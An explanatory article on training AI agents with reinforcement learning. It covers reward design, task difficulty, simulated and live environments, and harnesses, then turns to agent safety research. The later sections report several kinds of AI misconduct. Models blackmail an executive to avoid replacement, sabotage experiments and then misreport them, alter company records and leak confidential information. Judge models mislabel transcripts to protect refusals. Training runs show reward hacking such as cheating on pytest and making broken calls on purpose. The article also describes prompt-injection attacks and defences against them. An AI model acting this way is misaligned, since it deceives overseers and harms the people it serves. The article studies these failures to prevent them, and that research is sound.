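Suppose an agent tries eight times to move the client meeting and succeeds twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the actions in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones, in proportion to these advantages.

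If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all eight succeed, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Either way, the agent learns nothing from the task, however much computing the attempts used.

| Successes in eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.22 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
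| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. If one attempt in eight succeeds, this raises its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, whereas if four succeed, each one's advantage rises only from 0.5 to 1. Pandya and colleagues left out the division because it gives extra weight to tasks the agent nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

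Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also left out the division by standard deviation when training its own model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every attempt in a group is equally correct, only small differences in behaviour remain, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies them.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at producing solutions it could already find. If so, training would raise the average success rate but not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Cursor found that both rose while it trained Composer 2, which suggests the model learned to solve some new problems, at least in coding.

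### Why developers choose tasks of middling difficulty

The table above shows why tasks of middling difficulty are the most useful. They produce the largest advantages, and they are also the most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one of each is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% for a task the agent solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time, so more than nine in ten groups on that last task are wasted.

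Pandya and colleagues therefore had the model attempt every candidate task four times and kept those it solved one to three times. That left 353 tasks, of which they had labelled 189 as hard and only 40 as easy, so the filter didn't just pick easy ones.

Four attempts is a rough test, though, because a task with a true success rate of 50% gives four identical results one time in eight, and the filter then discards it. The filter also becomes outdated as the agent improves. Amazon AGI Lab deals with this by tracking success rates during training and drawing mostly on tasks that the agent solves 30% to 70% of the time. Cursor used increasingly difficult tasks in the later stages of training.

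*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (2026) provides some direct evidence that filtering tasks helps. Du, Gong and colleagues kept only tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solved at most once in four attempts and that needed a reasonable number and variety of tool calls. After training on the filtered tasks, the model averaged 49.6% on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, compared with 46.2% after training on the unfiltered tasks. But they filtered for difficulty and tool use together, so difficulty may account for only part of the difference.

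### Rewarding individual steps

With a reward only for the final outcome, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. A pointless click in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the click that saved the meeting. Over fifty turns this is a very crude signal, so Pandya and colleagues added a reward for each turn:

R(turn) = R(outcome) + R(step).

The outcome reward comes from the database grader. The step reward comes from GPT-4.1, which compares screenshots and gives 1 if the action took effect and the next turn built on it. It gives 0 for errors, repeated actions, aimless scrolling and stopping too soon. A turn's advantage is its total reward minus the average total reward of every turn in every attempt at that task.

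In an invented example, a group has two rollouts of four turns each. One succeeds despite a wasted click, and the other fails after two useful turns. The average reward is 9/8 = 1.125.

| Turn | Outcome | Step | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful turn in the success (three of these) | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.875 |
| Wasted turn in the success (one) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.125 |
| Useful turn in the failure (two) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 |
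| Wasted turn in the failure (two) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.125 |

Training now slightly discourages the wasted click, even though the rollout succeeded. In the failed rollout, it discourages the useful turns much less than the wasted ones.

The disadvantage is that the reward again depends on a model judge, with all the weaknesses of model judges. To limit the harm, Pandya and colleagues give no step reward for the last turn of a failed rollout and apply a small penalty for finishing with the wrong outcome. They also leave out the step reward when they test the model.

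The step reward also means the agent can learn from eight failed attempts at a task, because some turns in them will have been more useful than others. The paper doesn't mention this effect. It discards tasks the agent never solves on the grounds that the advantage would be exactly zero, but that is true only of the outcome reward.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning on five of the worlds, starting from the model trained by imitation. Success on 125 held-out tasks, 25 per world, rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of 11 or 12 tasks. Chance could easily shift a score on 125 tasks by four points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. They did not run a comparison with the outcome reward alone, so how much the step reward contributed is unknown.

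### Does a more realistic environment help?

The most direct test of whether realism improves transfer is also in Echoverse. Pandya and colleagues made training worlds for two public websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face. In the shallow version, tasks were short and self-contained. In the deep version, early actions changed what the agent could do later. They trained one model on rollouts from the shallow worlds and another on a similar number from the deep worlds, then tested both on the live sites:

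| Live site | Before training | After shallow worlds | After deep worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so a change of five points is about two tasks. The drop from 80% to 75% could well be luck, so it is weak evidence that training in a shallow world can be worse than no training. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing because it amounts to about six tasks and the number of rollouts that ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9.

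But the shallow and deep worlds also had different tasks. An agent that practises only short tasks might do badly on long ones even if it practised in a perfect copy of the site. The experiment is therefore better evidence that realistic tasks matter than that realistic software does.

There is stronger evidence for training in a variety of worlds. When Pandya and colleagues increased the number of rollouts in the same worlds from 6,400 to 20,000, success on WebVoyager's live sites rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and success on Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark, fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they varied the number of worlds instead, WebVoyager scores were highest with the full set.

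Even so, most of what the agent learned did not carry over to live sites. The model that gained about 31 points on Echoverse's own tests gained only 5.0 on WebVoyager and 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web, when it used a browser service that gets around bot blocks. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since the live benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public sites, while their worlds mostly involve changing things behind a login. That seems plausible, because success on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4% when they added their code-hosting world to an earlier mix. But this difference in coverage also means that the live tests provide little evidence about real mail or calendar accounts, which were the reason for building the worlds.

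Training on a narrow set of tasks can also improve performance on others. Training on only date pickers and nested filters raised success on unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0% to 57.3%, above the 52.0% of the model trained on all twelve worlds. It also raised the score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%. Training on date pickers alone raised success on unfamiliar filters to 82.1%, close to the 84.1% reached by training on filters. Much of the gain must therefore have come from something more general than knowing how filters work, such as checking that a click has registered.

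### Corecraft and coding puzzles

Surge AI's Corecraft, the simulated computer parts shop, is often the sort of thing people have in mind when they argue for realism. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks with 16 rollouts each. The pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Scores also rose on benchmarks from outside Corecraft:

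| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

The trained model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. Toolathlon includes work such as grading assignments and managing servers, which has little to do with selling computer parts, so the model learned something general.

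Mehta and colleagues credit the gains to Corecraft's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't compare it with a simplified version, so any decent environment might have produced the same gains. They also say that the gains were broadest on tasks structured like Corecraft's, but their breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores, so it can't show where the gains were.

Du and colleagues' results make the question of what carries over more pressing, because their environments hardly resemble real tasks. They turned programming puzzles into 13,000 small environments. In one, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see, by calling a tool that returns one element at a time.

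Training on these puzzles raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on τ-bench from 26.8% to 31.2% on airline tasks and from 41.4% to 54.4% on shop tasks, an average gain of 8.7 points. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its success rose from 66.8% to 80.8%. The puzzles contain no customers, orders or policies, but training on them improved the model's customer-service results about as much as training in a carefully built shop environment did.

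The two experiments used different models and different versions of the benchmark, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable. Smaller models also gained less from the puzzles, and one got slightly worse on τ²-bench. Still, the results suggest that transfer doesn't require realism. Du and colleagues noticed that trained agents planned further ahead before acting, which would help with tasks set in a shop or a kitchen.

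They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation in the same environments:

| Training method | Unseen puzzles | Average of other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Imitating the programs that solve the puzzles | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| Imitating a stronger model | 75.0% | 47.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 49.6% |

Du and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires active learning. Their results support imitation more than that conclusion suggests, since copying a stronger model gave 5.6 of the 7.3 points. Copying the perfect solutions did not transfer, perhaps because a program with the steps built in never has to explore.

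All these benchmarks are simulations too. They can show that an agent got better at using tools in general, but not that it can handle a product's particular permissions, odd controls and error messages. A faithful copy of the product should help most with those details, but hardly anyone has tested whether it does.

### Training on real websites

The real web is the most realistic place to train web agents, though realism is not the only consideration. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model there, with about 292,000 tasks on 127,645 websites. A typical task is to compare the prices and specifications of two products. The model's score rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, all on websites absent from training.

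This is strong evidence of transfer between websites, and the test is much larger than Echoverse's. The system collected 1,800 rollouts in half an hour while keeping a list of sites that blocked it, which shows that the live web can supply enough rollouts for reinforcement learning. But training on the live web works here because the tasks are mostly about finding information, which doesn't put anyone's account at risk.

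There was no database to check, so GPT-4o judged each rollout from screenshots against a list of criteria that a model had written. The same kind of judge scored the test, so if the agent learned to satisfy the judge's quirks in training, its test score would also rise. Bai and colleagues checked the judge against people on 80 rollouts and found that adding the criteria made it stricter and more accurate.

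They also varied the training, and the best score rose as they made these changes:

| Training set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Random selection from all tasks, most of them easy | 38.2% |
| Random selection, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9% |

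Removing subject areas hurt performance even though about 150,000 tasks were left, far more than the agent ever attempted. This agrees with Echoverse's finding about variety. The biggest single gain came from lowering the step limit, which has nothing to do with the environment's realism. Bai and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit favours rollouts where the agent made good decisions early over those where it found the answer by chance.

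The success of easy tasks in WebGym does not necessarily contradict the argument about middling difficulty, because WebGym used a different training method. It trained the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, without subtracting a group average, so even a task the agent always solved contributed something. The easy tasks also covered far more websites, so a developer who filters strictly for difficulty should check that the filter isn't removing most of the variety.

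### Matching the harness or varying it

An agent can also overfit to its harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways this can happen when a model is trained in a single harness. The model may produce tool calls in a format that other harnesses can't parse, depend on the order in which the harness presents the history, or rely on the harness to signal when to reflect and when to stop.

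A developer can train a model in the harness that customers will use, or in several. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its product's harness, with equivalent tools. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of the two approaches, in which the model first imitated rollouts from several outside harnesses, then did reinforcement learning in the one the company ships. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are trained to use their own companies' harnesses, which is one reason those harnesses keep improving.

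The evidence on training in several harnesses is mixed. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared a model trained in one harness, ZeroClaw, with one trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex:

| Tested in | Gain after training in ZeroClaw only | Gain after training in all three |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 3.3 points | 9.5 points |
| Codex | 4.6 points | 20.3 points |

Only the left column shows transfer to unfamiliar harnesses, because the model in the right column had trained in both harnesses. The table is therefore good evidence for training an agent in the harness it will use, but weak evidence that variety in training prepares it for a new one.

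Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested that directly and found almost nothing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rollouts from four harnesses and tested it in a fifth. They also compared computing advantages within each harness with computing them across all harnesses pooled together. If every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B, grouping by harness gives every attempt zero advantage. Pooling gives A's attempts a positive advantage and B's a negative one, so the model has something to learn from, but part of what it learns may just be how to use A's tools.

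| | Grouped by harness | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the four training harnesses | +0.48 points | +0.77 points |
| Gain in the unfamiliar harness | −0.03 points | +0.13 points |

None of these gains was clearly different from zero. By comparison, switching the harness from Aider to OpenHands raised the average success rate by 7.13 points, from 2.14% to 9.27%. The training was fairly weak, since it reused a fixed set of old rollouts on 183 tasks, and a model that fails more than 90% of the time produces few successes to learn from. A larger run could turn out differently. *Harness-S* (2026), which has the model learn from related harnesses that succeed where its main one fails, found gains that persisted in outside harnesses. A fixed mixture of harnesses transferred less well, and results still depended on the harness.

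For a company that sells one agent in one product, training in that product's harness is the safer choice. Training in a variety of harnesses makes more sense for a developer whose customers will plug the model into their own software.

### How Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training for that second situation. Xiaomi built "mini-harnesses" from a minimal loop with interchangeable prompts, tools and ways of managing the history, rather than use several commercial harnesses. Commercial harnesses contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward doesn't measure, so the model would learn to ignore them. Their parts are also hard to separate, which makes it difficult to change one thing at a time. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds harnesses from combinations of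 parts, and tests agents on combinations they haven't seen.

Xiaomi generated thousands of environments for office work from real files and local imitations of software. Its coding tasks included everyday requests from its employees, which should bring their wording closer to real use.

In the report, Xiaomi is unusually open about cheating during training. When asked to fix a bug in pytest, a program for testing code, the agent installed a newer release and read the fix there. Xiaomi removed later versions from the project history, blocked the network and had a separate agent search for remaining loopholes until it could find none. Xiaomi also continued auditing during training, and set the reward for any attempt confirmed as cheating to zero before calculating the group average.

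The reward for cheating has to be set to zero before the average is taken, because the average is subtracted from every attempt's reward. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds honestly, three cheat and four fail. If cheating counts as success, the average is 0.5, and the honest attempt and the cheats each get +0.5. If the cheats are set to zero first, the average falls to 0.125, the honest attempt gets +0.875, and the cheats get −0.125, the same as the failures.

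### Learning from live product use

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the user is the hardest part of Cursor's environments to simulate. Even a very good copy of an application leaves out the person using it, so Cursor also trains on what real users do. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, it collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs its usual tests and releases the new version.

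In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they occurred in real use, so there is no question of whether they carry over to it.

Live rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. One reason is probably that a real request usually happens only once, so there aren't eight attempts at it to compare. Users' reactions are also an imperfect measure of good work, since someone may keep an edit because they haven't noticed the bug in it.

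The model learned to exploit these weaknesses at least twice. Cursor originally discarded rollouts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task, and so avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have kept falling, but Cursor was monitoring it and changed the reward.

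Live training works for Cursor partly because programmers can inspect an edit and undo it, whereas nobody can take back a sent email. Cursor still does most of its training in simulation, in environments built to look as much like a user's computer as possible. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says one reason for this realism is that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it does in production.

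## Training agents to act safely when they have tools

Safety training, like capability training, can fail to carry over to new settings. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models for safety mostly on ordinary chat, and the vast majority of the examples included no tools. This was enough when people used the models mainly for conversation. Kutasov and colleagues now think the shortage of examples with tools largely explains why the models acted harmfully in simulated offices where they could send email.

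### The email agent and the affair

Anthropic published the office scenarios in 2025. In the best-known one, a model plays Alex, an agent that monitors a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex with another model that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%.

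The researchers deliberately closed off the better options. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive is out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. The rates therefore describe what models do without better options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, they saw no misconduct.

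The setting was also simpler than an office. In the first demonstration, the agent worked from screenshots of a mail program. This was too slow for hundreds of experiments, so in the comparison of 16 models, the agents received the emails as text.

### Three explanations for the behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations. The rewards in safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Training on other skills, such as coding, might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns from a huge collection of text. That text includes a lot of science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

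They favour the third explanation, and they tested it fairly directly in one experiment. They took a model straight from pretraining and trained it on fictional stories about an AI that behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. They then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

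Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research far more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and that safety training has tied good conduct more to the character called Claude than to AIs in general. A company that sells an assistant under its own brand name should probably test it under that name.

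To test the first two explanations, the researchers put four versions of a smaller model through further reinforcement learning. Even the version with no special preparation behaved better afterward, which is good evidence that the safety rewards weren't causing the problem. This result is weaker evidence against a side effect of training on other skills, because the run used only environments that targeted harmlessness. Models that had received only light chat training, and no reinforcement learning, blackmailed in over 60% of runs, which is better evidence against a side effect. It isn't quite conclusive, because the chat examples came from one of Anthropic's production training runs.

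### What each training set achieved

The researchers compared several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring the model's average rate of misconduct in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the rate was 22%.

The researchers first tried the training data that most closely matched the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected Claude's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well, and trained the model to imitate them. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

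Next they changed how they produced the responses, by giving Claude an extra instruction while it responded to similar scenarios. The most effective version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty, and to object loudly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to respond this way without it. The new responses explained why the harmful option was wrong, whereas the old ones often ignored that option. Training on the new responses brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%.

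The third kind of training set looked quite different from the tests. A user asks for advice on an ethical problem, and the model only has to answer. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect 20% or 25% of the network without human approval, up from the current 10%. Claude declines to choose a number, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

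| Training set | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | Not given | 19% |

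*Teaching Claude Why* gives the rate for the advice set as zero in its introduction. But its results section calls the increase to 19% without the rewriting step a 19-fold difference, so the rate was probably about 1%.

In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. These rates aren't comparable with the figures in the table, because the models had received only light chat training after pretraining and because the rates cover only blackmail. Models did not fully absorb the training, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

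In the last and simplest change, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety conversations, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved faster on the three tests than it did with the original conversations alone. The researchers describe the reduction in misconduct as substantial in the introduction but call the effect "small but significant" in the results section, which is the safer description. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

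### Why the closest match did worst

Surprisingly, training on 30 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests achieved less than training on 3 million tokens of advice. One likely reason is that most of the scenario examples showed Claude doing what it would have done anyway. They were its own responses, selected for good behaviour, and it may already have behaved well in roughly 78% of similar scenarios before this training.

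Kutasov and colleagues place more importance on explaining why an action is wrong. A model that only sees an AI decline to blackmail Kyle may learn little about other temptations, while an explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to falsifying a report. This fits the large difference in results between the two sets of near-test scenarios (15% and 3%), since the sets were similar in size and subject.

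The advice set and the near-test scenarios went through different processes, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the examples' subject from the effect of the responses' quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training works better when it looks less like the test. Nearly all of the advice set's success came from its final step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A fairer experiment would give both sets the same rewriting and the same number of tokens.

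The stronger argument for keeping training separate from the test is that it makes the test's results more informative. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models have a broad fault. If faulty models pass a test 10% of the time and sound ones always pass, a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being faulty. But if the developer first trains every candidate on near-copies of the test, and this raises the faulty models' pass rate to 95% without fixing the fault, a model that passes has about a 49% chance of being faulty. The developer then learns almost nothing from a pass.

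Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The model trained on advice, by contrast, also showed the least misconduct in a separate automated audit.

But the advice set wasn't completely independent of the tests. Its designers began by describing the behaviour that worried them, and they checked the test scores as they tried many variants of their training sets. Choosing the variant that scores best makes a test a less reliable measure, though much less than training on copies of the test does.

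Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's rules. It also makes sense for a developer to train on situations that agents often meet in use. The blackmail test is useful because it reveals a broader fault, but it isn't a sample of those situations.

### New failures in summer 2026

Since Claude Haiku 4.5, every Claude model has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for other failures in recent models from several developers. They wrote new simulated deployments and had an auditing agent called Petri run them. They ran three of the scenarios 20 times for each model:

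| Scenario | Misconduct counted | Most frequent | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder hides a payment while closing a start-up | Altering company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| An AI lab runs an experiment the agent objects to | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A lab publishes a misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

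The first scenario resembles ordinary office work. The founder asks the agent to send notices to investors, reply to a question and tidy a file of company assets. The file lists a $35,000 transfer to the founder, who calls the entry outdated and wants it removed. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it made the opposite mistake and warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should refuse in this situation and take no further action against the user.

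In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure it objected to would have no effect. It then reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 runs, also interfered but told the team.

Some failures are hard to count. In the third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Claude then gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post for researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to score this pattern, because Claude repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act and each message looked fairly reasonable.

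These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted each scenario while testing it on particular models. A low rate may mean only that they didn't find a version that would make a given model misbehave. Each rate also comes from only 20 runs, so a model with no misconduct could have a true rate as high as 16%.

The fourth failure affects training directly, because developers use model judges to grade conduct. Lynch and colleagues gave judges transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt said that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to refuse. In another, the "compliant" label had the bad consequence for the model being graded:

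| Judge | Wrong when the true label would discourage refusals | Wrong when the false label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the stated consequence. In its written reasoning, the judge sometimes acknowledged the refusal and then argued for the wrong label to protect it. Judges from other developers mislabeled 1% to 14% of cases in the first version, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

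A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model gave no label instead. A missing label is much better than a confident wrong one, because a developer can send unlabelled cases to a person. Leaving out the sentence about consequences also reduced errors, but only to 27.8%.

In several of these failures, unlike in the earlier blackmail, the agent acted for ethical reasons. Teaching models to reason about ethics might therefore make them more willing to override people. Lynch and colleagues didn't test this, and the instruction behind Anthropic's best near-test examples told Claude to leave final decisions to humans. A safety test should still include cases where the agent has a good moral argument for doing something nobody authorised.

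Some of the perfect scores on the older test may also be unreliable. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### When rewards teach the wrong lesson

Some failures have causes other than gaps in safety training. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed the incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic considered the behaviour more serious than the forms it had described in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes on its models.

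One suspected cause is reward hacking. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's investigation suggests that flawed training environments may teach models to put earning rewards ahead of following the intended rules. Kutasov and colleagues explained blackmail differently, but both explanations could be right because they concern different behaviour.

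An agent trained with a faulty grader may learn more than one shortcut. If a coding agent gets full marks by editing the tests it was supposed to pass, training makes that edit more likely, but it may also strengthen a general tendency to ignore restrictions that prevent a good score. When the agent is later used in an office, the same tendency might lead it to look for a way to edit a read-only document. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking generalises widely.

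Ethical advice may not be enough to counteract this. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. If thousands of coding tasks reward an agent for breaking rules, a developer needs to repair those tasks as well as add safety training. The investigation doesn't establish how much of the conduct in the real incidents came from such rewards. Finding out would require comparing models trained with and without the faulty environments.

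### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent can also do harm because someone else misleads it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The user's request is harmless and the agent has no bad motive, so training it to refuse harmful requests from users won't necessarily help.

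Anthropic trains for this with reinforcement learning. It places injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them. It also uses classifiers, separate programs that scan incoming content and flag likely attacks. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested several models against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment:

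| Model | Successful attacks, model alone | Successful attacks, with improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. A test of the model alone would therefore greatly overstate the risk to users of the full product and understate the risk to a company using the same model without the safeguards.

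Even 1.4% can be a lot if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has success rate p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1.4% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 76%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts aren't independent: an agent that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. But the calculation shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

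Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that on tasks where the agent controlled a computer, single attempts succeeded about 0.4% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and 18% to 20% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

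No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a good result but covers only the attacks tested. Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which learns from its successes and failures against the company's browser agent. OpenAI uses the attacks this system finds to improve its defences, and expects to keep working on the problem for years.

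*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent against an attacker that adapts during training. One model simulates the web pages, a second proposes tasks, and a third, the attacker, inserts an injection. The task writer is rewarded for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and the attacker is rewarded for turning a success into a failure. As the agent improves, the tasks and attacks therefore have to get harder. A small agent trained this way completed more tasks both with and without attacks, and the gain held against a stronger attacker that wasn't used in training.

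The agent's improvement in ability also carried over to a real browser. Hashmi and colleagues don't claim the same for its resistance to attacks, which matters more for safety. Their attacker's reward may also miss some of the worst cases. If an attack makes the agent forward confidential emails while still drafting all the replies correctly, the agent has arguably completed the user's task, so the attacker might earn nothing unless the judge checks for side effects.

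The wording of the attacks needs to be realistic too. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) warns that attacks on real websites can differ from synthetic ones, so scores on synthetic attacks may not indicate how well a defence works in deployment. Its designers keep the text of observed injections unchanged and rewrite the rest of the page to protect privacy. They also point out that converting a page to another format can remove or alter an injection. For instance, an agent that reads a page's underlying code can still find white text on a white background, but an agent that works from screenshots may never see it. Developers should therefore test an agent on pages in the format the product will give it.

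## Forecasting a model's conduct by replaying real traffic

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, is meant to estimate directly how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users, which the blackmail and tampering scenarios can't measure. OpenAI takes real conversations that people had with an old model, has a new model write the next response, and calculates how often the new responses contain a given fault. That rate is the forecast for the new model's release.

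### How the simulation works

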